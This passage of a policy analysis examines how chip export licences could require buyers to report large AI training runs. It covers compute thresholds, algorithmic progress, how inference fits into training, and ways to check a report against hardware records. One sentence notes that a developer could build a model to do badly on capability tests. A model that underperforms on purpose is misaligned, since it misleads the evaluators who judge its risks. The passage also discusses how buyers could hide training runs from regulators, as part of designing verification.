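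**Penalties.** Fines under American export law can reach twice the value of the transaction, which would be a serious threat for an order this large. Egan and Heim's history of bank reporting suggests that enforcement matters as much as the size of the fine. Between 1972 and 1985, American regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting requirement, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985, reporting rose sharply, although customers also became more evasive. Unlike those banks, a foreign company with few American assets might not pay, and the government would then have to cut off its trade instead. BIS can add a company to its Entity List, which restricts its purchases of American technology in general. Because that threat covers more than chips, it may still matter after the buyer no longer needs the next generation of them.

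A chip could be built to require a digital licence that the supplier or a regulator renews periodically. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal in which a chip falls to 1% of its performance when the licence expires. At that speed, 35,000 GB300s would need about nine years to reach 10^26 FLOP. Unlike the threat to withhold shipments, the threat to let a licence expire would work just as well on old chips as on new ones.

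The paper cites an estimate that mechanisms of this kind would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. If chip companies started now, they would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, and chips already sold would be unaffected. Intel's On Demand, a commercial precedent, uses licences to unlock features of its processors, but a licence that enforced reporting would have to withstand a government that owned the chips and wanted to break it.

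Buyers would also have to trust whoever controlled the licence. Aarne and Petrie (2025) point out in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that a group of countries that designed the mechanism could build in flaws and use them to restrict another group's chips. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action when the same technology is used for both checking and enforcement. This would make the mechanism easier for buyers to accept but harder to use over something as minor as a late report.

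Heim and colleagues rate suspending cloud service as "highly feasible", since providers control the machines and already suspend accounts. A provider could also slow a customer's computing or give it fewer chips while investigating. These measures work with chips of any age. However, the customer can move to another provider and may have saved enough of its partly trained model to continue training there.

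Rival suppliers would weaken nearly all of these levers. A rival's chips could be worse than Nvidia's and still have this effect, if the buyer preferred them to continued reporting. Most buyers would probably accept a simple notice while American chips remain clearly better, because a notice costs little compared with the price of 35,000 chips. They would have more reason to refuse the code and data disclosures in the 2025 draft, or a licence that lets a foreign government slow their chips. Once a buyer has a good alternative, the supplier can rely only on penalties that reach the buyer's other business and on licences in the chips it has already sold.

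### An illustrative clause

The following clause is an illustration for an export licence. It is not the wording of any government or proposal.

1. *Threshold.* The buyer must report every training run above 10^26 FLOP that uses any of these chips, including runs by customers that rent them. Later training of the same model counts towards the total, and operations on 8-bit numbers count in full.
2. *Timing.* The buyer must notify BIS at least 30 days before the run starts. If an unreported run reaches half the threshold, the buyer must notify BIS within two days. It must send final figures within 30 days of the end of the run, and confirm every quarter that it has reported all such runs.
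3. *Contents.* The report must name the developer and the data centre and give the number and type of chips, the start and end dates and the total FLOP. The buyer does not have to hand over code, training data or model weights.
4. *Confidentiality.* BIS may use the report only to enforce this licence and assess risks to national security. It may not show the report to other companies, and needs the buyer's consent to share it with another government.
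5. *Consequence.* A buyer that misses a report has 14 days to correct this. After that, exporters must stop deliveries, servicing and software updates until it does. BIS may fine a buyer that knowingly files a false report and refuse it future licences.
6. *Duration.* The duty lasts until the buyer destroys the chips or, with BIS's permission, transfers them to an owner that accepts the same terms.

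The half-threshold rule covers runs that grow beyond the original plan. On 35,000 GB300s, it would give BIS about two weeks' notice before the run passed 10^26 FLOP. Without the quarterly confirmation, a buyer with no large runs and a buyer hiding them would both send nothing. The buyer could still train a model the size of GPT-4 without telling BIS. A threshold of 10^25 would cover that model, but a buyer with this many chips could then have to report every few days.

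## What do export conditions make recipients report now?

American export measures from 2025 and 2026 mostly require information about where chips go and who uses them. A draft that the government withdrew in March 2026 came closer to requiring information about what the chips compute, and so does one exemption in the November 2026 rule on rented chips. The reporting terms for the sales to G42 and Humain are not public.

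| Measure | Who reports | What the reports cover | Training runs? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Data-centre operators seeking approval; large buyers in allied countries | Customers, security, supply outside allied countries | Only indirectly, through licences to export some trained models | Never enforced; repealed November 2026 |
| Approvals for G42 and Humain, November 2025 | The two companies | Not published | Not known | Approved |
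| Rule on chips for China, January 2026 | Exporters applying for a licence | Shipment volumes, factory capacity, the buyer's checks on its customers | Not among the main conditions | Final rule |
| Draft rule, March 2026 | Exporters and buyers | Reportedly, how buyers use their infrastructure | Not known | Withdrawn |
| Rule on remote access, November 2026 | Exporters and others that transfer chips | Shipments to American companies in five countries; exempt recommender systems | Not mentioned in BIS's summary | In force |

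### How export rules count computing power

Several of these measures set limits in total processing performance (TPP), the product of a chip's speed and the bit length of its numbers. If a chip's speed varies by number format, its TPP is the highest result across formats. An H100 performs 989.5 trillion dense operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or about 15,800. The result is the same with 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast. The law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, which also comes to 15,800 each.

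A GB300 has a TPP of about 40,000 in either of those formats. But Nvidia also designed it to do about 15 × 10^15 dense operations a second with 4-bit numbers, which raises its TPP to 60,000. Under export rules a GB300 therefore counts as nearly four H100s, although it is only about two and a half times as fast with 16-bit numbers.

The November 2026 rule has a threshold of 12 million TPP, which is about 760 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,832) or 200 GB300s. Those 760 H100s have a peak speed of 750,000 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers (12 million ÷ 16). At 40% of that peak, they would take about ten and a half years to perform 10^26 operations (3.3 × 10^8 seconds at 3 × 10^17 operations a second).

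| Limit in TPP | Where it applied | H100s | Time for those H100s to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million | Computing rented to Chinese and other listed companies, November 2026 | 760 | 10.6 years |
| 253 million | Buyer's certificate goes to BIS before export, January 2025 | 16,000 | 6 months |
| 790 million | Basic quota for a country, January 2025 | 50,000 | 59 days |

A customer with 760 H100s can still train a substantial model. It could perform about 2.3 × 10^24 operations in 90 days and, in a year, nearly the 10^25 at which the EU requires notification. Repeating GPT-4's training would take a little over two years. The threshold is therefore strict if the aim is to stop frontier training, but BIS applies it to access, and a customer that only runs finished models counts the same as one that trains them.

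### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule days before leaving office in January 2025. The rule would have required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere, with exceptions for allies and quotas for most other countries.

It built on the scheme for approved data centres in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024). Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that BIS might ask operators for detailed information about their customers, security and compliance procedures before approving them. The operator's government would also have to assure the United States that the technology would be safe. BIS might learn from a customer list that an AI developer rents half of a data centre, but not that the developer started a large training run there in March.

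The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* updated this scheme and added exceptions to the licence requirement. Under an exception for allied countries, the buyer had to sign a certificate covering supply outside those countries, including through the cloud. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, BIS had to receive the certificate before the first export if the shipments exceeded 253 million TPP. A buyer of slightly fewer than 16,000 H100s could therefore have reached 10^26 FLOP in about six months without first sending BIS even this certificate.

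Most countries outside the group of allies had a quota of 790 million TPP, which they could double through an arrangement with the US government. To apply the quotas, BIS would have needed to know how many chips had gone to each country, but not how anyone had used them.

The rule did use training computation for one purpose, which was to control exports of advanced models' weights. The control applied if the developer kept the weights private and had used at least 10^26 operations to train the model. A company that applied for a licence to export such weights would have revealed that it had completed a run of that size. But BIS would have found out only after the run, and only if the company wanted to export the weights.

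BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) notes that BIS planned to repeal it formally by the end of the 2026 fiscal year, in September. BIS repealed the rule in November, as part of the rule on remote access. Morrison Foerster list the control on model weights among the provisions removed by the repeal. BIS had created the data-centre scheme in a separate rule, so the repeal did not in itself end that scheme.

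### The approvals for G42 and Humain

The November 2025 approvals for G42 and Humain are the clearest known case of the US government making a large chip sale depend on reporting. The Commerce Department announced that both companies would have to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". It added that BIS was "engaging with the companies" about these requirements and would monitor compliance on an ongoing basis.

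The announcement does not list the requirements or give a schedule for the reports. "Reporting requirements" could mean a list of serial numbers and locations, the names of customers, notices of training runs or all of these. The announcement also does not make clear whether BIS had settled the terms when it approved the sales.

At 60,000 TPP per chip, 35,000 GB300s come to 2.1 billion TPP. That is more than two and a half times the basic quota the Diffusion Rule would have given all of the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia, and it exceeds even the doubled quota of 1.58 billion. At this scale, it matters whether the unpublished terms cover training. The approvals show that the US government is willing to attach a reporting duty to chip supply, but they can't be counted as a precedent for training-run reports.

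### H200s for China

Under *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, a rule published on January 15, 2026, BIS reviews applications to export certain chips to China and Macau case by case. It previously presumed that it would deny them. The chips include Nvidia's H200, which is as fast as the H100 but has more memory.

The conditions, as printed in the Federal Register (2026), mostly concern supply:

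- The exports must not divert factory capacity from chips for American users.
- Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- The recipient must check its customers rigorously, to prevent unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

The exporter therefore needs sales figures for both markets, and the Chinese recipient needs to know who its customers are. These checks are meant to stop unauthorised people from using the chips. They don't limit what an authorised company trains or require it to tell BIS about a training run.

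The 50% limit also allows more exports as American sales grow. If a chipmaker shipped 200,000 H200s to customers in the United States, it could ship up to 100,000 to China and Macau. A developer that obtained a third of those could train a model with 10^26 FLOP in about 90 days. BIS would know how many chips had been approved for export and who was due to receive them, but it could not tell from the sales figures whether the developer used its chips for one large training run or for answering customers' questions.

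If a particular licence required notice of training runs, that requirement would not appear in the general rule. The published text therefore shows what BIS requires of every applicant, but not everything it may have asked of individual ones.

### The draft of March 2026

In March 2026 the press reported on a draft rule for chip exports that would have relied more on monitoring after the sale. Exporters would have monitored the chips they sold, governments would have given assurances, and American officials would have visited sites. For small orders, the draft would have required software that stopped buyers from joining the chips into larger clusters.

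Some buyers would reportedly also have had to disclose how they used their infrastructure. Of the reporting terms known from these measures, this came closest to a general report on compute use. But it could mean a list of customers, a breakdown of use between training and inference, or a description of each large run. These would give BIS very different amounts of information, and the reports do not make clear which one the draft would have required.

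The anti-clustering software would have made large runs impractical rather than relying on buyers to report them. A buyer with 1,000 GB300s (an illustrative number) that could not be connected to any others would need more than three years to reach 10^26 FLOP. As long as the software worked, a supplier's government would have little reason to ask such a buyer for training notices. For larger orders, where the buyer needs a big cluster for legitimate work, the government would still have to rely on disclosure and inspection.

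The government withdrew the draft the same month, so none of these terms ever bound an exporter or buyer.

### Chips rented from abroad

The November 2026 rule dealt with a gap between buying chips and renting them. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, even if the company itself is located elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed this in May. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule did not suspend this requirement, because the requirement was older than that rule.

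The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the different treatment of rented computing to a 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to export rules. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore needed a licence to receive 1,000 H100s, but export rules did not bar it from using the same number in someone else's data centre. Morrison Foerster call some of BIS's new statements about the legality of such past arrangements "contestable".

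The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now requires a licence if the supplier knows that its chips will go to a data centre, in any country, that provides more than 12 million TPP to such a company. BIS adds up computing power across "linked" data centres, which are sites networked to share resources and work as a unit. It is less clear whether BIS will also add up the computing power provided to different customers. The BIS summary of the control refers to access for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster describes a threshold for "companies". The difference could decide whether chips for a data centre that rents 200 H100s to each of five Chinese customers need a licence.

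The duty can also arise after delivery. If a data centre later starts providing this much computing to a listed company, its owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, must get a licence. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027. If they continue without a licence after that, they face "future export restrictions". BIS considers applications case by case.

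To comply, data centres and chip exporters must investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. According to BIS's summary, operators do not have to send BIS a regular list of those customers. An operator would have to disclose the customer when applying for a licence, and BIS could then ask about training or require notice of large runs as a condition of the licence. If the operator finds no listed company among its customers, the check may not lead to any report.

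A separate part of the rule makes it harder for chip factories and packaging companies to show that a customer's advanced chip falls outside the strictest controls. That part concerns who designs chips and where the designers are based, so it does not affect reports from data centres.

### The exemption for recommender systems

Recommender systems choose which products or posts to show each user of a shop or social network. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems from the new licence requirement because it does not consider them an equal threat to national security. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026), the exemption applies only to computing used exclusively for such systems, and only if the companies involved meet reporting requirements.

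Here, whether a licence is needed depends on what the chips are used for. Suppose a data centre rents 2,000 H100s to a Chinese online shop. The data centre can use the exemption if the shop only uses the chips to recommend products, but not if the shop also uses them to develop a general-purpose chatbot. Someone therefore has to find out what the shop is computing, which a check of its ownership would not show.

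Even so, the exemption depends on a model's purpose, regardless of how much computation went into the model, so reports under it are not training-run reports. Chips covered by the exemption may spend much of the day training recommender systems. A developer in Riyadh or California that trains a frontier model doesn't need the exemption, so it has nothing to report under it.

### American companies in five countries

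The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if certain reports are filed. These reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

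Stan says the American companies must file the reports. Morrison Foerster says, more precisely, that the duty falls on whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips. If a server maker ships chips to an American cloud company in Malaysia, the server maker would report. The cloud company would report if it later transferred the chips. This makes sense for tracking deliveries, since the sender knows what it shipped and where, but not for tracking training.

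Export conditions depend on who owns a data centre, where it is and who its customers are. Consider three hypothetical data centres with 35,000 GB300s each. The first belongs to a Saudi company in Riyadh that trains its own models. The exporter needs a licence because the November rule restored earlier requirements for a group of countries that includes Saudi Arabia, and any duty to report training would have to be in the terms of that licence. The second belongs to an American cloud company in Malaysia, and its supplier can use the exemption by filing monthly reports. The third belongs to a Norwegian company that rents 250 of its chips, or 15 million TPP, to a Chinese developer. Because of that amount, a supplier that knows about the rental needs a licence for the advanced chips it sends to the site.

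Any of the three could complete a 10^26 run in about a month. The monthly reports on the second would show that the chips had reached an American company, and the licence application for the third would identify the Chinese customer. If the Norwegian company ended that rental before more chips arrived, its supplier would no longer need a licence under this control, even if the company then used all 35,000 chips for one training run of its own.

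BIS has also warned that if governments tolerate evasion, it may restrict imports from their countries, require new chip licences or downgrade the countries' status in the export-control system. Governments therefore have a reason to keep track of chips on their territory. Since July 2025, for example, Malaysia has required companies to get permits to export high-performance American AI chips or move them through the country. Like the American reports, these permits track where the chips go.

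The terms may still change. BIS issued the 132-page rule without the usual prior notice and comment (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*), but it is accepting comments until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment in particular on the TPP threshold and the method of adding up linked sites.

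## What would a report reveal, and what would it miss?

Suppose the Saudi company with 35,000 GB300s did have to report a training run, and the supplier's government asked for everything in the illustrative clause and in BIS's two 2024 proposals. Most of the answers would help officials prepare for a new model, but few would help them judge how dangerous it was, and those would arrive last.

| Item | What officials could infer | Mainly useful for |
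|---|---|---|
| Developer | Who owns it, what it has built before, whom to call | Preparing |
| Site | Whether these chips belong there, where to send an inspector | Preparing |
| Chip type and number | The most computation the run could use | Preparing |
| Dates | When a model might be ready, and how long they have to arrange tests | Preparing |
| Total FLOP | How the run compares with those behind earlier models | Preparing, and a rough guide to danger |
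| Purpose | Which experts to involve, if the answer is honest and specific | Preparing |
| Security measures | How easily someone could steal the model's weights | Judging danger |
| Test results | What the model could do when testers tried it | Judging danger |

Officials can check the reported number of chips, dates and total compute against each other. If the company reported using 10^26 FLOP on all 35,000 chips over 33 days, the chips would have averaged 40% of their peak speed, which is plausible. The same total over 60 days would mean an average of only 22%. The chips might have stood idle after a failure, or the company might have understated the total. Officials couldn't tell which from the report alone, but they would know to ask the company why the average was so low.

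In its September 2024 Federal Register proposal, BIS said it wanted red-team results on four dangers: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence events, and a model's ability to copy itself. A government supplying chips to a foreign buyer would care most about those results, but nobody can test a model before it exists, so an advance notice could at best describe the developer's planned tests.

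### Why total FLOP gets so much weight

That leaves total FLOP as the main early sign of what a model might be able to do. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that it is the best available measure for deciding which models deserve a closer look.

A developer can estimate how many operations a training run will take before it starts. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A company that plans to train a trillion-parameter model on 17 trillion tokens needs about 10^26 operations. It has to make this estimate anyway to know how many chips to book.

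Large training runs are also expensive. Heim and Koessler put the cost of renting chips for 10^26 operations at about $70 million, assuming $1.80 per H100-hour. If the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed, the cost would be nearer $126 million. Most universities and start-ups would therefore fall below a threshold at that level. A developer that cut its computation to stay under the threshold, without improving its algorithms, would get a worse model.

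Scaling laws, regularities that researchers have measured across many training runs, link training compute to capability. As developers use more computation, a model's loss (its error in predicting data) falls along a fairly smooth curve, and models with lower loss tend to do better at practical tasks. More capable models can also do more harm if misused. Heim and Koessler accept that each of these links is loose, and call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They would use a compute threshold only as a filter. Crossing it would trigger a notice and tests, and the test results would determine what precautions the developer must take.

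Capability tests are an alternative to training compute as the filter, but their results change with small changes in how testers phrase a question, and it is hard to prove that a model lacks an ability. A developer could also build a model to do badly on the tests.

The threshold of 10^26 operations was meant for models beyond the frontier, but it now probably covers models that already exist. As of July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of no model that a developer had officially reported as exceeding it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest training runs have now probably passed it, and the computation used to train the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year.

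Leading developers still spend heavily on computation. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. This spending includes the cost of serving customers, so it is only weak evidence about training. As I read the evidence, the case for a filter based on computation is still good for finding the largest new models, but weaker for finding every dangerous one.

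### How a fixed threshold ages

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less computation, so over time more capable models fall below a fixed threshold. Researchers disagree widely about how fast this efficiency improves. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a 2024 estimate of two- to sixfold a year, and Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives a range of 3- to 60-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) instead measures how much better models became at a fixed training budget. Its estimates run from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year on its own capability scale, with a median of about 0.4.

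By a middle estimate, which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) takes from earlier research, the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 2.83 a year, or by half every eight months. The 2023 executive order set its threshold at 10^26 operations about 3.1 years ago. At that rate, the computation needed has since fallen by a factor of 2.83^3.1, or about 25, so a developer could now use about 4 × 10^24 operations to match a model that would have needed 10^26 when Biden signed the order.

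| Yearly fall in computation needed | FLOP needed now to match 10^26 in October 2023 | Time on 35,000 GB300s |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.2 × 10^25 | 3.9 days |
| 2.83-fold | 4 × 10^24 | 32 hours |
| 6-fold | 4 × 10^23 | 3 hours |
| 60-fold | 3 × 10^20 | 9 seconds |

The last row is hard to believe, since it implies that a run smaller than GPT-2's could match a model at the 2023 threshold. A 60-fold rate might hold for a short period or a particular kind of task, but probably not across three years and every ability. Even the middle estimate may be too high for developers with small budgets. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and training data. Both changes help larger runs more, and later gains may follow the same pattern.

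Prices have fallen faster. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell about 13-fold a year. In one of their examples, OpenAI's o3 model scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science in early 2025 at 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. Other estimates, from studies cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025), range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year.

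These figures measure the price of running a model, which can fall without any change in the computation needed to train it. Chips get cheaper, engineers write better software for running models, and competition cuts profit margins. Roodman and Bye found that prices fall at a rate of 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance. A developer may even lower the price per answer by using more computation in training to make a small model good enough to replace a large one.

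If BIS had lowered its threshold 13-fold a year since October 2023, the threshold would now be about 3.5 × 10^22 operations, and the Saudi buyer's chips would reach it in 17 minutes. That is less than a hundredth of the level that the middle estimate of algorithmic progress would justify.

Other trends are a reason to raise the threshold. As chips improve and budgets grow, more companies can afford a run of 10^26 operations, including many whose models are well behind the frontier. If the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year, in four years they would use about 600 times as much computation as they do today. A fixed threshold can therefore miss a growing number of dangerous models each year while also requiring more reports on ordinary ones.

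### When training consists largely of inference

Training now involves inference as well as feeding a model existing text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model grades the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Producing those attempts is inference, and so is producing synthetic data, which is text that one model generates for training another.

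In 2025, the think tank IFP argued that export controls had missed a chip useful for developing frontier models, Nvidia's H20, which the United States allowed China to buy at the time. IFP's reason was that the H20, though not especially fast at training, is 20% faster than the H100 at inference.

Reinforcement learning and longer answers seem to have mattered a great deal. Since OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the best score on Epoch AI's capability index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this ability. The comparison does not separate their effects, but a report on the initial training run would cover neither method.

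Whether a report covers this work depends on how the rule defines training. BIS's proposal included any process by which a model "learns from data using computing power", and named reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example. That definition doesn't make clear whether the computation that produced the data counts. The preamble to the EU's AI Act explicitly counts synthetic data generation. Heim and Koessler would count only the initial run, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much computation. The highest figure they knew of was 14%, apart from one small robotics model. Their approach was reasonable in 2024, but an authority should no longer assume the later stages are small. It could ask for separate totals for initial training, reinforcement learning and data generation.

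### Building on a model from elsewhere

A buyer may not need a large training run. It can download a model whose developer has published the weights and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further for the buyer's own purposes. It can also use distillation, which trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. If fine-tuning takes 1% of the original computation, adapting a model trained with 10^26 operations takes 10^24 operations, or eight hours on the buyer's 35,000 chips.

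Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improving a model after its initial training run can raise its performance as much as using 5 to 20 times more training computation would. A model trained with 10^25 operations could then perform like one trained with 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. They doubt that such improvements let a model catch up with one several generations ahead, partly because some of the techniques work better on larger models. But the models a buyer can start from keep improving. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier.

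The illustrative clause counts later training towards a model's total, so a buyer that added 10^24 operations to an open model trained with 10^26 would have to report it. This closes part of the gap but creates two problems. The buyer may not know the original total, and every small adaptation of a large open model would require a notice, even one that only trained the model on a company's product catalogue.

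The buyer could also run the model without training it further. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. If one copy needed eight GB300s (an illustrative figure), the buyer could run more than 4,000 copies at once. Barnett is particularly concerned about models that can do AI research, because many copies could discover better algorithms through inference alone.

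More inference can also partly substitute for training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers immediately might require only 10^24 in one that reasons longer or tries repeatedly. It finds that the EU threshold, the revoked American order and Britain's voluntary approach all leave out inference. Barnett adds that if dangerous uses need very large amounts of inference, they may be feasible only on big clusters. A government that supplied such a cluster would know it existed, but training notices would not reveal this use.

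### What else could a buyer report?

Suppose that over 90 days the Saudi company divides its 76 million chip-hours as follows. These invented figures assume that its chips achieve 40% of peak when updating parameters and between 10% and 40% during inference, which often leaves chips waiting for memory.

| Work | Chip-hours | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Updating a model's parameters | 7.6 million | 2.7 × 10^25 |
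| Generating attempts and synthetic data | 23 million | 2 × 10^25 to 8 × 10^25 |
| Answering customers | 45 million | 4 × 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^26 |

If the 10^26 threshold counts only parameter updates, the company has nothing to report. Four changes to the rule would give different results.

**A falling threshold.** If BIS lowered the threshold to match the middle estimate of algorithmic progress, it would now be 4 × 10^24, and the company would have to report the training if it was a single run. But a run of that size costs only about $5 million at $1.80 per H100-hour, so many more developers would have to file, and this company could have to file every 32 hours. Most of the reports would concern models that are unremarkable today. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a warning that thresholds low enough to catch small but dangerous systems would disrupt many harmless academic and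 business projects. Heim and Koessler mention a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run to date. That would limit the number of reports, but the threshold would rise as the largest runs grew, while the computation needed for a dangerous model fell.

If the rule counted all development compute, adding the attempts and synthetic data would bring the company's total to between 4.8 × 10^25 and 1.1 × 10^26, so it might or might not have to report. The total depends on how efficiently its chips ran, which the company would have to measure. It would also have to log failed experiments and decide how to divide the compute used to generate data among the models that share it. False alarms would come from companies whose many small experiments add up to 10^26 without producing a strong model.

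**Reports by company.** A government could require a report from any company that controls more than, for example, 10,000 H100-equivalents. The Saudi company would easily exceed this threshold and would file one report covering all its models, however it divided the work. This is probably the lightest burden per model, and it avoids arguments about where one run ends and the next begins. But it would cover an online shop that uses its chips only for recommendations, and miss a small company that fine-tunes a powerful open model. The rule would also need to count subsidiaries' chips together, or a large company could stay below the threshold by splitting its chips among them.

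**Compute-use reports that include inference** would show all three rows of the table. Officials would see that the company spent three times as many chip-hours generating attempts and data as updating parameters, a sign of serious development work that a training notice would miss. They would not see whether the 45 million hours of customer work was harmless. Heavy inference is normal for a cloud company, so treating it as suspicious would produce constant false alarms. The company would also have to sort its work into categories every quarter.

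Chip-hours by chip type are a better unit than FLOP for the inference part of such a report, because a FLOP count would miss much of the growth in the world's capacity for running AI agents. Epoch AI estimates that this capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, because agent capacity also depends on memory and the links between chips.

An authority could limit the reporting burden by asking only for chip-hours in three or four categories and the name and origin of any model that used more than a tenth of the total. The Saudi company's report might then fit on one page. If the customer work ran on a downloaded model, the authority could test its own copy of that model without asking what any customer had typed.

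## Can a report be checked against the recipient's hardware?

A short account of chip-hours by type of work is useful only if the authority can tell whether it is true. One way to check is compute accounting, which compares the chip-hours a data centre had available with the chip-hours its declared work would have used.

### How many hours must the recipient explain?

Over 90 days, 35,000 GB300s supply 75.6 million chip-hours. A training run of 10^26 FLOP at 40% of the chips' dense 16-bit peak would use about 27.8 million of those hours, or 37%. If the recipient can show that more than 63% of the hours went to other work, too few remain for a hidden run of that size.

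The 63% figure depends on how fast the hidden run could go. A developer that used its chips more efficiently, or trained with 8-bit numbers, would need fewer hours for the run, so the recipient would have to explain more of its chips' available hours.

| Assumed speed of a hidden run | Chip-hours for 10^26 FLOP | Share of the quarter | Share the recipient must substantiate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 30% of peak | 37.0 million | 49% | 51% |
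| 16-bit, 40% of peak | 27.8 million | 37% | 63% |
| 16-bit, 50% of peak | 22.2 million | 29% | 71% |
| 8-bit, 40% of peak | 13.9 million | 18% | 82% |
| 8-bit, 50% of peak | 11.1 million | 15% | 85% |

The authority can't measure the efficiency of a run it doesn't know about, so it should assume high efficiency. Baker and colleagues report that training commonly achieves around 50% of peak, so 71% is a safer requirement than 63%. If the developer might use 8-bit numbers, 85% is safer still.

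A run can also last longer than a quarter. Over a year the same chips supply 307 million hours, and a 10^26 FLOP run at 40% of peak takes only 9% of them, so the authority should add up several quarters instead of checking each one separately. Lowering the threshold would also mean that a reportable run could take a smaller share of the hours. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs less than 4% of a quarter's hours, and ordinary gaps in a company's records could easily be larger than that. Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to work that occupies thousands of chips for months, partly because it is hard to distinguish small violations from statistical noise with methods based on sampling and estimates.

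All of this applies only to the chips that the recipient has declared, since finding undeclared sites takes other methods.

### Job records and invoices

Data centres already record which jobs ran on which chips and for how long. Avellar and Grunewald would use these records to audit cloud providers. The provider would calculate the operations in each job with the formula for a run's size and add up each customer's jobs. It would then compare the total with the hours it billed, and report to BIS or an accredited auditor twice a year. A provider that can't measure the share of peak could use a standard assumption instead. Avellar and Grunewald think BIS could introduce such audits within about a year, and rate their effectiveness as medium. A run divided among several providers would show up only if the providers pooled their reports.

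An invoice is fairly good evidence because the customer has a copy and usually no reason to help hide a training run. When a company trains on its own chips, there is no customer with a matching record. In the Saudi company's illustrative quarter, invoices could verify at most the 45 million chip-hours of customer work, or 60% of the total. The other 31 million hours would be enough for a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP at 40% of peak. To rule out such a run, the company would need other evidence for about 3 million hours of its own work.

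Invoices for inference also have to be converted, because AI services often charge by the token rather than by the chip-hour. The authority can work out how many operations the tokens required and then use a formula from Baker and colleagues:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × assumed share of peak)

The result of this check depends on what share of peak performance the authority assumes the chips achieved. If the assumed share is too low, the authority credits the company with more hours than the work took, and a hidden run could fit into the difference. If it is too high, an honest company fails the test. Suppose the chips achieved 10% of peak while answering customers, but the authority assumed 40%. It would credit the company with only 11 million of the 45 million hours. That would leave 34 million hours unexplained, more than a 10^26 run needs,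 even though the company had reported truthfully.

This is a serious problem for companies that mostly sell inference. Baker and colleagues note that the share of peak can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, hardware and software. They suggest estimating the best rate each kind of work can achieve in practice, and helping honest companies reach it. But that help would give the recipient engineering knowledge that the supplier's government may not want it to have.

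### Re-running part of the work

An inspector can test whether declared work took place by repeating some of it. During training, developers save copies of the model's parameters, called checkpoints. The inspector picks two neighbouring checkpoints at random, repeats the training from the earlier one with the same code and data, and compares the result with the later one. For inference, the inspector can rerun a random sample of prompts. The method also works for some non-AI jobs, such as a physics simulation that saves its state at intervals.

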